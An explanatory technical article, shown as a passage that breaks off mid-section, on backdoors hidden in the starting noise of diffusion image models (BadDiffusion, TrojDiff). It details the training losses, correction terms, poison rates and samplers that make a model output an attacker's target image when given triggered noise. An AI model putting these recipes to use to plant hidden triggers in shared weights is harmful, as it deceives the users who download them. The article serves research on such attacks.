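# Backdoors planted in the noise and sampling process of diffusion models

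## How diffusion models turn noise into images, and what a backdoor in them is

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images by removing noise. It starts from a tensor of random numbers, which in the basic version has the same dimensions as the image, and removes the noise in many small steps. Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image generator, works this way, and researchers have also applied the method to audio, video and molecules. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that somebody trains into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Since 2022, several research groups have shown that the trigger can be placed in the random starting tensor. The backdoored model still generates ordinary images from ordinary random numbers, but when the trigger is added to them, it generates an image the attacker chose in advance.

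### Adding noise and learning to remove it

Most of this work builds on the denoising diffusion probabilistic model, or DDPM, with which Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed that the approach could produce high-quality images. A DDPM has a forward process, which destroys an image and involves no learning, and a reverse process, which the network learns. The forward process runs for T steps (1,000 in their experiments). Each step shrinks the image slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise:

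x_t = √(1 − β_t) · x_{t−1} + √β_t · ε

Here x_0 is the clean image, with pixel values between −1 and 1, and ε is a fresh tensor of independent standard normal numbers. The constant β_t sets how much noise step t adds; Ho and colleagues let it grow from 0.0001 to 0.02. Since a sum of Gaussians is again Gaussian, one can jump from the clean image to any step at once:

x_t = a_t x_0 + s_t ε

The weight of the image is a_t = √ᾱ_t, where ᾱ_t is the product of the factors (1 − β) up to step t. The weight of the noise is s_t = √(1 − ᾱ_t), so a_t² + s_t² = 1. On the schedule just given, the image's weight is about 0.28 halfway through and about 0.006 at the end. The last tensor, x_T, is effectively pure noise from N(0, I), the distribution in which every entry is an independent standard normal number.

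To train the network, one picks an image, a step t and a noise tensor ε at random, mixes them by the formula, and has the network estimate ε from the mixture. This network is the noise predictor ε_θ(x_t, t), where θ stands for its weights. The loss is the squared error of the estimate:

‖ε − ε_θ(a_t x_0 + s_t ε, t)‖²

An estimate of the noise also gives an estimate of the clean image, because the mixing formula rearranges to x̂_0 = (x_t − s_t ε_θ(x_t, t)) / a_t. When x_t is mostly noise, a_t is tiny, and dividing by it magnifies any error in the noise estimate. This is one reason to approach the image gradually and re-estimate it along the way. The noise estimate ε_θ(x_t, t), divided by −s_t, also approximates the score, which is the gradient of the log-density of noisy images at step t. The score gives the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable.

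### Samplers

The network only estimates noise. A separate rule, the sampler, uses each estimate to compute the next, cleaner tensor, and users can change samplers without retraining the network. This complicates an attack because the backdoor is in the weights, but the user picks the sampler.

The original DDPM rule goes by the name of ancestral sampling. It starts from x_T drawn from N(0, I), subtracts a portion of the estimated noise, rescales, and then adds a small amount of new noise:

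x_{t−1} = (x_t − (β_t / s_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √(1 − β_t) + σ_t z

The tensor z is a fresh standard normal draw at every step except the last, where it is zero. Ho and colleagues tried setting σ_t² both to β_t and to a slightly smaller value, and got similar results. Because of the fresh draws, the same starting noise can produce very different images.

Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, noticed that the training loss depends on how each x_t relates to x_0 and not on the path between successive steps. Many reverse procedures therefore fit one and the same trained network. Theirs, DDIM, first estimates the clean image and then puts it back at the noise level of the next step:

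x_{t−1} = a_{t−1} x̂_0 + √(s_{t−1}² − σ_t²) · ε_θ(x_t, t) + σ_t z

with σ_t = η · (s_{t−1} / s_t) · √β_t. The number η controls the randomness. At η = 1 the rule is the DDPM sampler again. At η = 0 the fresh noise disappears and x_T alone fixes the image. DDIM can also skip most of the steps, and here the setting makes a visible difference. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 × 32-pixel photographs in ten classes, Song and colleagues measured a Fréchet inception distance (FID, an image-quality score on which lower is better) of 4.67 for 50 steps at η = 0, against 8.01 at η = 1. With all 1,000 steps the two settings scored 4.04 and 4.73.

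What happens as the steps become infinitely many and infinitely small was the subject of Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*. In that limit DDPM generation becomes a stochastic differential equation (SDE) that runs backwards in time from T to 0:

dx = −β(t) · [½x + ∇log p_t(x)] dt + √β(t) dw̄

The density of noisy images at time t is p_t, its gradient term is the score, and w̄ is Brownian motion, the continuous counterpart of adding fresh noise at each step. The same paper pairs this equation with an ordinary differential equation (ODE) that contains no random term:

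dx = −½β(t) · [x + ∇log p_t(x)] dt

The SDE and the ODE have the same marginals, meaning that their samples have the same distribution p_t at every time t, although individual samples follow different paths. The ODE has no noise term, and its score term is half the size of the SDE's. The SDE needs the larger score term because the noise it adds keeps spreading the samples out. The equality of the marginals also assumes that the samples start from p_T, the distribution of ordinary noise, which triggered noise does not follow.

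Ancestral sampling is one way of discretizing the SDE. DDIM with η = 0 is an ODE sampler, as are the newer and faster DPM-Solver and UniPC. The choice of sampler has little effect on the quality of clean images. On CIFAR-10, with a DDPM-type model and 1,000 steps, Song and colleagues report an FID of 3.24 for ancestral sampling and 3.59 for their basic ODE sampler. A user who downloads a model therefore has good reason to switch to the fastest sampler.

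### What a backdoor adds

To backdoor an image classifier, the attacker stamps the trigger on a few training photographs and relabels them as the target class. Ordinary training then teaches the model to associate the trigger with that class. A diffusion model takes noise as its input and returns a whole image, so relabelling data is not enough, and the attacker changes the training loss.

Adding photographs with a trigger patch to the training set would not teach a diffusion model to respond to that trigger in its starting noise. By the last step of the forward process, only about 0.6% of the patch's strength is left, under full-strength noise, so no training example shows the model starting noise that visibly carries the trigger. The model would learn only that some photographs have patches in them. Chou, Chen and Ho (2023) argue in *VillanDiffusion* that traditional data poisoning does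 not work on diffusion models because these models learn the score of the data distribution, not the distribution itself.

Attackers get around this by training the network on a second forward process as well as the normal one. The second process starts from the image they want, called the target, and ends in noise centred on the trigger instead of on zero. Reversing it turns triggered noise into the target. *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) introduced the first such attack, BadDiffusion, which shifts the DDPM forward process towards the trigger. *TrojDiff* (Chen, Song and Li, 2023) biases the noise differently, allows whole classes of images as targets and also changes the sampler. VillanDiffusion generalises the construction to many noise schedules and model types. Other attacks put the trigger in the text prompt and leave the starting noise unchanged.

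A network can easily detect a faint pattern in a tensor of random numbers because the pattern covers many entries at once. The standard triggers in BadDiffusion's CIFAR-10 experiments measure 14 × 14 pixels in three colour channels, or 588 numbers. If, for illustration, the trigger shifts each number by 0.5, half a standard deviation, no single entry is enough to reveal it. But the sum of the 588 entries divided by √588 is near 0 for ordinary noise and near 12 for triggered noise, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases, so the two hardly overlap. The backdoor will also not activate by accident, since ordinary noise has less than one chance in a billion of getting even halfway to the triggered value.

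Chou and colleagues define two goals for an attacker, utility and specificity, and later papers have kept these terms. Utility is the quality of the images the model generates without the trigger, which should match that of a clean model. Specificity is how reliably and exactly the model produces the target from noise containing the trigger.

### The threat model

In BadDiffusion, an attacker trains a diffusion model, or fine-tunes somebody else's, and publishes the weights with a description of the dataset and the image quality. A user downloads the weights, generates images, computes quality scores, and accepts the model if the scores are about as good as described. The attacker fully controls training, including the data, the loss, the learning rate, and whether to start from scratch. In VillanDiffusion, Chou and colleagues keep this arrangement, name Hugging Face as a site where users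 download models, and let the user hold part of the clean training data for the check.

The check, though sensible, misses the backdoor because it starts every image from ordinary noise and so tests only the model's normal behavior. To notice a problem, a user would have to guess the trigger or search for it.

In TrojDiff, Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the training procedure and has a special sampling procedure for triggered noise. They motivate the attack with the risk that someone may have manipulated the training data developers collect from open sources, but adding bad images to a web scrape would not be enough to carry it out.

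People build on model weights released by strangers, which gives attackers an opportunity to distribute backdoored models. Chou and colleagues cite Waifu Diffusion, a third-party model fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion, as the kind of release an attacker could imitate, though they do not suggest that it contains a backdoor. They argue from this opportunity and do not report an actual attack. They explain fairly well how the weights could reach users, but leave a gap at the next stage.

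### Who supplies the triggered noise

A backdoor in the starting noise works only if someone puts the trigger there, but sampling software normally draws that noise itself. The algorithm that Ho and colleagues published starts by drawing this noise, called x_T. Entering a seed number only selects one of the ordinary draws, which won't contain the trigger by chance.

The attacker can also download the published model and run it on triggered noise. TrojDiff comes closest to assuming this, with the user sampling normally and the attacker activating the backdoor. This is a rather weak threat, because a person with the weights on their own machine can already make or paste together any picture they like. The backdoor lets them show that the picture came from a particular organisation's model. *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (Truong, Dang and Le, 2024) describes a more damaging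 version, in which attackers backdoor a reputable organisation's model through poisoned training data, wait until it is widely used, and then publish the trigger so that anyone can make it produce violent or otherwise sensitive images. This would harm the organisation, but poisoned data alone would not plant the attacks described above, so the attacker would also need access to the training code. An owner could use the same mechanism for a benign purpose, as the VillanDiffusion paper mentions, by treating the trigger as a secret query that identifies the model as theirs, like a watermark.

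The danger is greater if an application lets callers supply the starting tensor, because an outsider can then trigger the backdoor in a model that someone else hosts. An interface that accepts only a prompt and a seed number does not allow this. A tampered sampling script could also insert the trigger, though an attacker who controls the script hardly needs a backdoor in the weights.

Backdoor attacks are most convincing in editing tools, where the user supplies the initial image, such as a blurred photograph to restore or a picture with a missing area to fill in (inpainting). The trigger can be a visible object in that image. Chou and colleagues used a pair of eyeglasses in their experiments on faces. A user could unknowingly set off the backdoor with a photograph that someone else had prepared.

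In BadDiffusion's threat model, the target should appear when "the initial noise or the initial image" contains the trigger. The paper does not specify who puts the trigger there. VillanDiffusion doesn't either, though it also allows triggers in text conditions. Most of the evidence on these attacks therefore concerns what happens once triggered noise reaches the model. Whether an attacker could supply that noise depends on the application around the model.

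### How researchers measure success

For utility the usual measure is FID. One passes a set of real images and a set of generated images through a pretrained classification network, records the internal features, and compares their means m and covariance matrices C:

FID = ‖m_real − m_gen‖² + Tr(C_real + C_gen − 2(C_real C_gen)^{1/2})

The FID is zero when the two sets of images have identical statistics. The score depends on the number of images and the details of the computation, so comparisons across papers can mislead. For a DDPM on CIFAR-10, Ho and colleagues report an FID of 3.17, while Chou and colleagues measure 14.83 for a clean pretrained model, comparing 10,000 generated images with the 50,000 training images. A backdoored model with an FID of 10 would look poor beside 3.17 but excellent beside 14.83. The fair comparison is with a clean model in the same experiment.

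When the target is a single image, specificity is usually measured as the mean squared error (MSE) between the generated image and the target, averaged over pixels and then over many samples. A lower MSE is better for the attacker, but it has to be compared with the score of a model that has no backdoor. In Chou and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, a clean model given triggered noise scored 0.106 when the target was a small pattern in the corner, 0.241 when it was a hat and 0.338 when it was a shoe. These scores were the same whether the trigger was a grey box or a stop sign. An MSE of 0.1 would therefore mean that the attack failed if the target was the corner pattern, but partly succeeded if it was the shoe.

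An average MSE near zero means the backdoor worked on nearly every triggered sample, but an intermediate value is not enough to tell how often it worked. Suppose half of the triggered samples reproduce the corner pattern perfectly and the other half come out as they would from a clean model. The average MSE is then about 0.05, the same as if every sample had an MSE of about 0.05.

Many papers also report the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. SSIM is easier to interpret than MSE because models that fail to produce the target image get similar scores whatever the target is. In Chou and colleagues' tests, the clean model scored below 0.001 for every target.

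Neither measure works when the target is a class, such as any picture of a horse, because there is no single image to compare with. Researchers then report an attack success rate, the share of triggered samples that count as hits, typically determined with a classifier. Unlike an average MSE, this rate shows how often the attack succeeds, but the standard is looser because a sample only has to be recognisable as a horse, not match one image pixel by pixel.

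## BadDiffusion: shifting the forward process towards a trigger

Chou and colleagues released BadDiffusion in December 2022 and presented it at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2023. The attack adds a second forward process through the loss on some of the training samples, and leaves the network's architecture and the sampler unchanged. The algebra is short and worth following in full because TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion rework the same terms.

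### A forward process that ends at the trigger

The attacker picks a trigger g, a target image y and a mask M, a tensor with ones where the trigger sits and zeros elsewhere. They also set aside some of the training photographs and paste the trigger over each one:

r = M ⊙ g + (1 − M) ⊙ x

Here ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and x is the photograph. The poisoned image r is the same photograph with the trigger covering part of it. In the face experiments, r is a portrait with eyeglasses pasted on.

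BadDiffusion's second forward process fades the target into noise centred on r:

x'_t = a_t y + (1 − a_t) r + s_t ε

The target and the noise have the same weights as the image and the noise in the clean process, so the only new term is (1 − a_t) r. In the first steps, a_t is close to 1 and x'_t is almost the target. Halfway through the schedule, the weight of r is about 0.72. At the last step, x'_T is practically a draw from N(r, I), which is the poisoned image r plus standard Gaussian noise.

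Written one step at a time, with α_t = 1 − β_t, the process is

x'_t = √α_t · x'_{t−1} + (1 − √α_t) r + √β_t ε

Each step multiplies the previous tensor by √α_t, as in DDPM, and adds (1 − √α_t)r. The two formulas agree. After the step, the weight of r is √α_t (1 − a_{t−1}) + 1 − √α_t, which equals 1 − a_t because √α_t · a_{t−1} = a_t.

Subtracting r from both sides of the direct formula makes it simpler still:

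x'_t − r = a_t (y − r) + s_t ε

This is the ordinary mixing formula with y − r in place of the clean image. The second process is therefore an ordinary DDPM process that the attacker has shifted by r, so any result about DDPM also applies to x'_t − r.

Chou and colleagues' paper also gives a second definition of x'_t, below the formula for the reverse step, in which r has the weight s_t instead of 1 − a_t. This definition remains in the conference version, but it must be a misprint, since the derivation in the appendix uses 1 − a_t. The difference is large enough to ruin a reimplementation. For example, at ᾱ_t = 0.25, s_t is 0.87 and 1 − a_t is 0.5.

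### The correction term

To reverse the process, the attacker has to rely on the user's sampler. With α_t in place of 1 − β_t, the standard ancestral step is

x_{t−1} = (x_t − (β_t / s_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √α_t + σ_t z

Because x'_t − r behaves like an ordinary noisy image, the correct reverse step for the second process is the same rule applied to x'_t − r, with the true noise ε in place of the estimate. Moving r to the right-hand side gives

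x'_{t−1} = (x'_t − (1 − √α_t) r − (β_t / s_t) ε) / √α_t + σ_t z

Compared with the standard step, this subtracts an extra (1 − √α_t) r. The sampler has no slot for such a term, so the attacker hides it in the network's noise estimate. The sampler multiplies that estimate by β_t / s_t before subtracting it, and the network must therefore output

ε + c_t r, where c_t = (1 − √α_t) s_t / (1 − α_t) = s_t / (1 + √α_t)

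The shorter form of c_t follows from 1 − α_t = (1 − √α_t)(1 + √α_t). Since α_t lies between 0.98 and 0.9999 on the usual schedule, c_t is very nearly s_t / 2. It rises from about 0.005 at the first step of the forward process to about 0.5 at the last.

The product c_t r is the correction term. It makes the network overestimate the noise by a multiple of the poisoned image, so that the sampler removes some of that image along with the noise. Chou, Chen and Ho, in *BadDiffusion*, the slides for their conference poster, label it "Remove Face + Eye Glasses". On a poisoned sample the loss becomes

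‖ε + c_t r − ε_θ(x'_t, t)‖²

and on a clean sample it stays the ordinary DDPM loss.

Substituting the label into the ancestral step shows that the step lands back on the path. The weight of the target becomes a_t / √α_t = a_{t−1}, and the weight of r becomes (1 − a_t − (1 − √α_t)) / √α_t = 1 − a_{t−1}. These are the weights in the forward formula at step t − 1.

The noise takes one more line. What remains of ε has the weight √α_t · s_{t−1}² / s_t, and the sampler adds fresh noise with variance σ_t². Truong and colleagues give the standard choice of that variance as β_t s_{t−1}² / s_t². The two noises are independent, so their variances add up:

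α_t s_{t−1}⁴ / s_t² + β_t s_{t−1}² / s_t² = s_{t−1}²

because α_t s_{t−1}² + β_t = s_t². The noise level is also right, then, and the new tensor has exactly the distribution of x'_{t−1}. Repeating the step leads to the target.

A single pixel with round numbers makes this concrete. Suppose ᾱ_t = 0.25, so that a_t = 0.5 and s_t ≈ 0.866, and let α_t = 0.99. The poisoned image has the value r = 1 at this pixel, the target has y = −0.5, and the noise drawn is ε = 0.2. Then

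x'_t = 0.5 · (−0.5) + 0.5 · 1 + 0.866 · 0.2 ≈ 0.423

c_t = 0.866 / (1 + 0.995) ≈ 0.434

label = 0.2 + 0.434 · 1 ≈ 0.634

An ancestral step with this estimate, leaving out the fresh noise, moves the pixel from 0.4232 to 0.4180. The forward formula gives the same value. One step earlier, the weights of y and r are 0.5025 and 0.4975, so these terms contribute 0.2462, and the remaining noise contributes 0.1718. If the network had output the plain noise of 0.2, the pixel would have moved only to 0.4230. This error of 0.005 is small, but it has the same sign at each of the thousand steps, so the errors add up.

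c_t is derived from the ancestral sampling step and does not fit other samplers, so the backdoor largely fails when the user switches to DDIM or DPM-Solver.

### Training on r, sampling from g

Before training, the attacker randomly selects p% of the dataset to poison, where p is the poison rate. Training then follows the usual DDPM loop, except that for each poisoned sample the program builds r from the photograph, mixes y, r and ε into x'_t, and uses ε + c_t r as the label. The photograph only supplies the surroundings of the trigger, and the target image is always y.

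One network has to learn both tasks, with no input that marks a sample as poisoned. At high noise levels, it can identify poisoned samples by the trigger in r, which is nearly at full strength. At low noise levels, the trigger has almost gone but the target is plainly visible, so the two tasks do not conflict as long as the target looks unlike the training photographs.

The check above assumed that the network outputs its label exactly, but it can only approximate it. Within the trigger area, y and g are the same for every poisoned sample, so the noise follows from x'_t by subtraction. Outside this area, r is a different photograph in each sample, so the best the network can do is output an average over the photographs that fit its input.

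Training also differs from use. The second forward process ends at N(r, I), which is noise added to a whole photograph with the trigger on it. To activate the backdoor, Chou and colleagues start the sampler from N(g, I), which is noise added to the trigger alone. Outside the trigger, g is zero, which is mid-grey on the scale from −1 to 1, so this start corresponds to a poisoned photograph with a blank background. Training contains few such photographs, if any.

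The derivation doesn't guarantee that this start works, but it does in the experiments. This is probably because the network has seen the trigger on thousands of different backgrounds, always with the same target, and has learned to ignore the background. According to the slides, the face model produces the target whether or not the input contains a face. Training on r is also useful in image editing, where the input is a real photograph that happens to contain the trigger.

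### How much poison it takes

Chou and colleagues ran most of their tests on CIFAR-10. They fine-tuned all layers of Google's public DDPM, google/ddpm-cifar10-32, for 50 epochs (passes through the training set) with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.0002. They used Tesla V100 graphics cards for everything in the paper. The triggers were the grey box and the stop sign, each with five possible targets: the trigger's own pattern in the same place, that pattern moved up and to the left, a small pattern in the corner, a shoe and a hat.

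For every combination, they generated 10,000 images from triggered noise and averaged the results over three training runs. The table gives the lowest and highest values among the ten trigger-target pairs. All figures come from sampling without clipping the intermediate images to the pixel range. Adding this clipping to the sampler blocks much of the attack.

| Poison rate | MSE to the target | SSIM to the target |
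|---|---|---|
| 0% (clean model) | 0.106 to 0.338 | below 0.001 |
| 5% | 0.051 to 0.166 | 0.27 to 0.65 |
| 10% | 0.0026 to 0.0095 | 0.92 to 0.99 |
| 20% | 0.00001 to 0.0007 | 0.989 to 1.000 |
| 30% | 0.000006 to 0.00009 | 0.997 to 1.000 |
| 50% | 0.000003 to 0.00002 | 0.997 to 1.000 |

In these results, a reliable attack needs a poison rate of about 10%, and a near-perfect copy of the target needs about 20%. Chou and colleagues conclude that 5% is sufficient for an effective backdoor in most of the settings. The results don't support this, because at 5% the error is still between 30% and 68% of a clean model's error on the same target. The backdoor has clearly begun to form at that rate, so the milder claim in the paper's introduction, that 5% is enough for the attack "to take effect", is fair. The researchers' slides put the requirement at 5 to 10%.

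Together, the MSE and SSIM suggest that the triggered samples at 5% are a mixture of hits and misses more than uniformly blurry versions of the target, though the averages do not prove it. If each sample either reproduced the target perfectly (a hit) or came out as it would from a clean model, the share of hits would be one minus the ratio of the MSE to the clean model's MSE, and the average SSIM should be about the same number. For the grey box and the shoe, the MSE implies 70% hits and the SSIM is 0.63. For the grey box and the hat, the figures are 34% and 0.31. In all ten pairs, the SSIM is within 0.11 of the share that the MSE implies. At 10%, the same calculation gives a hit share of 94% or higher.

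Some of the variation is probably between training runs. The paper reports the grey box trigger with the hat target at a 5% poison rate and 50 epochs more than once, with an MSE of 0.158 in one place and 0.0735 in another. These figures should describe the same experiment but differ by a factor of two, and the claim depends on results at this poison rate.

Later work also supports the higher figure. *TooBad* (Truong and Le, 2026) says that earlier attacks on diffusion models typically require a rate of 10% and at least 30 to 50 epochs of training on benchmarks such as CIFAR-10. Truong and Le are promoting an attack that needs less, so they have a reason to make earlier attacks look demanding, but their estimate fits the original BadDiffusion data better than the 5% claim does.

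How much this matters in practice depends on what limits the attacker. Truong and Le argue that attackers can usually poison only a small fraction of the training data. That is true of someone who slips images into a dataset, but a BadDiffusion attacker writes the training code and can set the poison rate to 20% as easily as to 5%, limited only by the quality of the clean images. The rate makes more sense as a measure of how hard the backdoor is to learn. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of such attacks, uses it this way.

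### Training time

Chou and colleagues also measured the backdoor after every ten epochs. These are the MSE values for the grey box and the hat, where a clean model scores 0.241:

| Epochs | 5% poison | 20% poison | 50% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.211 | 0.084 | 0.0007 |
| 20 | 0.164 | 0.0071 | 0.00004 |
| 30 | 0.142 | 0.0006 | 0.00001 |
| 40 | 0.0733 | 0.00003 | 0.000004 |
| 50 | 0.0735 | 0.00001 | 0.000004 |

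The BadDiffusion paper states that ten epochs are enough for the hat at a 20% poison rate. That is generous, since the MSE at that point is 0.084 and the SSIM is 0.61. The SSIM reaches 0.97 after 20 epochs. At a 50% poison rate, ten epochs are enough. The corner pattern takes longer than the hat. At a 20% poison rate, its SSIM is only 0.56 after 20 epochs and reaches 0.93 after 30.

Poison rate and training time partly substitute for each other. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 40 epochs at 5% and 10 epochs at 20% both show the network 100,000 poisoned samples. The resulting errors are roughly similar, at 0.073 and 0.084 for the hat and 0.056 and 0.076 for the corner pattern. The experiment was not designed to test this, but the results suggest that the network can learn the backdoor at 5%, only more slowly.

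The comparison with training from scratch supports this reading. Chou and colleagues reset the same network to random weights and trained it for 400 epochs, again with the grey box:

| Poison rate | Target | MSE, fine-tuned for 50 epochs | MSE, from scratch for 400 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Corner | 0.053 | 0.00005 |
| 5% | Hat | 0.158 | 0.000003 |
| 20% | Corner | 0.00015 | 0.000009 |
| 20% | Hat | 0.00001 | 0.000002 |
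| 50% | Corner | 0.00002 | 0.000008 |
| 50% | Hat | 0.00001 | 0.000002 |

The BadDiffusion paper describes the attack as about equally precise whether the model is fine-tuned or trained from scratch. That is reasonable at poison rates of 20% and above, where both errors are too small to see, but wrong at 5%. At that rate, the model trained from scratch reproduces the target almost perfectly, with an SSIM of at least 0.999, while the fine-tuned model has an SSIM of 0.42 for the corner target and 0.31 for the hat.

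So a 5% poison rate can be enough, given 400 epochs. The experiment does not show whether the random starting weights or the eightfold training time made the difference, because both changed at once. Chou and colleagues say they trained both schemes to convergence, but in the epoch-by-epoch results for the corner pattern at 5%, the error was still falling between epochs 40 and 50. Fine-tuning for longer at 5% would have separated the two explanations. They also trained each model from scratch only once, so those figures are not averages over several runs.

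Fine-tuning is still the obvious choice for an attacker. It takes an eighth as many epochs as training from scratch, and raising the poison rate to 20% recovers nearly all the lost precision.

### The size of the trigger

A larger trigger is easier to pick out from noise, so the backdoor should be easier to learn. Chou and colleagues tried both triggers at five sizes from 18 × 18 down to 4 × 4 pixels. They do not state the poison rate beside these results, but the figures for the standard 14 × 14 size closely match those at 5%.

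At 5% poisoning, enlarging the grey box from 14 × 14 to 18 × 18 pixels reduced the error from 0.160 to 0.013 for the hat, from 0.104 to 0.025 for the shoe and from 0.054 to 0.010 for the corner pattern. This was much of the improvement that doubling the poison rate would have brought. A 4 × 4 box hardly worked for the larger targets. The hat's error, for example, was 0.233, against 0.241 for a clean model.

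With the stop sign as trigger, the error varies more with trigger size than Chou and colleagues report; they describe it as stable however small the trigger is. With the shoe as target, the MSE goes from 0.139 for the largest sign (18 × 18) to 0.168, 0.112, 0.043 (8 × 8) and 0.205 (4 × 4). Luck in training is the only obvious explanation for why the error was three times lower with the 8 × 8 sign than with the 18 × 18 one, and it fits the instability at 5% noted above. The 4 × 4 sign did give the worst result for all five targets, with an SSIM of only 0.07 for the corner pattern.

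A 4 × 4 patch covers only 48 numbers. With the same shift of half a standard deviation as in the earlier illustration, the standardised sum over the patch moves by about 3.5 instead of 12. Triggered noise still differs from ordinary noise, but much less clearly, and the network has only a few thousand poisoned photographs to learn the difference from.

### Larger images and image repair

CIFAR-10 images are tiny, so Chou and colleagues repeated the attack on CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits at 256 × 256 pixels. They fine-tuned another public Google model for 100 epochs, with a batch size of 64 and a learning rate of 0.00008. They ran the training once per setting. The trigger was a pair of eyeglasses, and the target was a picture of a cat, a harmless stand-in for an offensive image. A second model used a grey box as the trigger and the hat as the target.

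| Poison rate | MSE, eyeglasses to cat | MSE, grey box to hat |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (clean model) | 0.385 | 0.252 |
| 20% | 0.0033 | 0.066 |
| 30% | 0.0003 | 0.0011 |
| 50% | 0.00002 | 0.00007 |

BadDiffusion's conclusion that a 20% poison rate is enough on CelebA-HQ holds for the eyeglasses trigger. For the grey box, about a quarter of the clean model's error remains at 20%, and the attack becomes reliable only at 30%. Both rates are well above what CIFAR-10 needed, even though training ran for twice as many epochs. The CelebA-HQ experiments differ from the CIFAR-10 ones in resolution, subject matter, learning rate and batch size, and two trigger-target pairs are too few to tell which difference makes the backdoor harder to plant.

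In the last experiment, Chou and colleagues put the trigger in damaged pictures. They used the CIFAR-10 model with the stop sign as the trigger, the corner pattern as the target and 10% poisoning. They damaged 2,048 images by adding Gaussian noise, cutting out lines or cutting out a box, then gave the model 400 steps to restore each one. The model repaired the pictures without a stop sign and returned the corner pattern for those with one. They scored the repairs with LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look to a person. Because the score reflects how well a repair matches the original photograph, it is weaker evidence of the attack's precision than the MSE figures for triggered noise. However, this experiment comes closest to the situation the second forward process was built for, in which the sampler starts from a real photograph with the trigger on it.

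## TrojDiff: biased noise, whole classes as targets and a changed sampler

BadDiffusion turns noise containing a trigger into one particular image, without changing the sampler. TrojDiff can also turn such noise into many different images of one class, such as horses, but it requires a changed sampler. Chen and colleagues released TrojDiff in March 2023, three months after BadDiffusion came out, and both papers were presented at the same CVPR conference. Chen and colleagues call TrojDiff the first Trojan (backdoor) attack on diffusion models, while Lin and colleagues count both attacks among the first.

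### Mixing the trigger into the noise

BadDiffusion adds the trigger on top of full-strength noise. TrojDiff takes a weighted average of the two:

x_T = (1 − γ) δ + γ ε

The trigger δ is an image with pixel values between −1 and 1, and γ, which is between 0 and 1, sets how much randomness remains. The starting noise follows N(μ, γ²I), with μ = (1 − γ) δ. Most of the experiments use a picture of Hello Kitty as the trigger and set γ to 0.6. Where the picture is white (δ = 1), the entries of the starting noise have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.6.

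Chen and colleagues average the trigger with the noise, rather than adding it directly, to keep the values near the range from −1 to 1. DDPM scales its images to this range, and they assume that the noise also roughly stays within it, so adding a trigger would push the values out. This assumption is loose, because about a third of standard normal values lie outside the range. A backdoor does not need this restriction, since BadDiffusion works without it.

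Averaging noise with the trigger also typically gives it smaller values than ordinary noise. A CIFAR-10 starting tensor has 3,072 entries, and for ordinary noise the mean of their squares is almost always within 0.08 of 1. With γ = 0.6, it is between 0.36 and 0.52, depending on the trigger. The network could therefore recognise blended noise by its low variance alone, without recognising Hello Kitty. A test using scaled-down noise with no picture would have shown which cue the network uses, but Chen and colleagues did not report one.

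TrojDiff's other trigger is a patch, a small white square in the bottom right corner. Here δ is an all-white image and γ becomes a mask with a separate value for each pixel. γ is 1 outside the square, which leaves ordinary noise there. It is 0.1 inside the square, so the noise values there have a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the square looks almost solid white.

### The second forward process

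TrojDiff's second forward process is the DDPM mixing formula with γε + μ in place of the noise:

x_t = a_t x_0 + s_t (γε + μ)

Here x_0 is a target image. The trigger and the noise grow in a fixed ratio. In BadDiffusion, the trigger's weight, 1 − a_t, grows more slowly. Halfway through the schedule it is 0.72, compared with 0.96 in TrojDiff.

For the reverse process, the attacker also needs the formula for a single step:

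x_t = √α_t · x_{t−1} + k_t μ + √β_t · γε

The constant k_t sets how much of the trigger the process adds at step t. It has to be chosen so that the amounts add up to the weight s_t in the direct formula. Each later step shrinks what the earlier ones added, which gives the condition

k_t + √α_t · k_{t−1} + √(α_t α_{t−1}) · k_{t−2} + … + √(α_t ⋯ α_2) · k_1 = s_t

The first value is k_1 = s_1, the second is k_2 = s_2 − √α_2 · k_1, and so on up to k_T. Chen and colleagues compute the values one after another in this way because, they write, they could not find an analytic solution. There is a simple one, though. All the terms on the left except the first are √α_t times the same sum for step t − 1, which equals s_{t−1}. Therefore

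k_t = s_t − √α_t · s_{t−1}

On the usual schedule, k_t starts at 0.01, falls to about 0.003 within the first few dozen steps and rises back to 0.01 by the end.

### A sampler that knows the trigger

The training label for a triggered sample is plain ε, as in an ordinary DDPM:

‖ε − ε_θ(a_t x_0 + s_t (γε + μ), t)‖²

The noise actually present in the input is γε + μ. To output ε, the network has to notice the trigger, discount it and scale the rest back up to full strength. An ordinary sampler would then subtract the wrong amount of noise, so Chen and colleagues wrote a Trojan sampler that takes μ and γ into account at every step. It first estimates the clean image:

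x̂_0 = (x_t − s_t γ ε_θ(x_t, t) − s_t μ) / a_t

It then combines this estimate with the current tensor, the trigger and some fresh noise:

x_{t−1} = (√α_t · s_{t−1}² / s_t²) x_t + (a_{t−1} β_t / s_t²) x̂_0 + m_t μ + γ σ_t z

where m_t = (s_{t−1} β_t − √α_t · s_{t−1}² k_t) / s_t² and σ_t² = β_t s_{t−1}² / s_t². The published sampling formula has the term m_t μ inside x̂_0 instead. This must be a slip, because the derivation just before it has the term where it stands here. Inside x̂_0, the factor a_{t−1} β_t / s_t² would shrink it to almost nothing at most steps.

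Substituting x̂_0 and collecting the terms gives a much shorter rule:

x_{t−1} = (x_t − k_t μ − (β_t / s_t) · γ ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √α_t + γ σ_t z

This is the ordinary ancestral step, except that it subtracts k_t μ and multiplies both the estimated noise and the fresh noise by γ. The subtraction keeps the trigger on its schedule, because (s_t − k_t) / √α_t = s_{t−1}, and the trigger disappears at the end, where s_0 = 0. BadDiffusion builds a similar subtraction into its training label.

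### Three kinds of target

Since x_0 can be a different image in each training sample, the target can be a whole class. Chen and colleagues tried three kinds of target:

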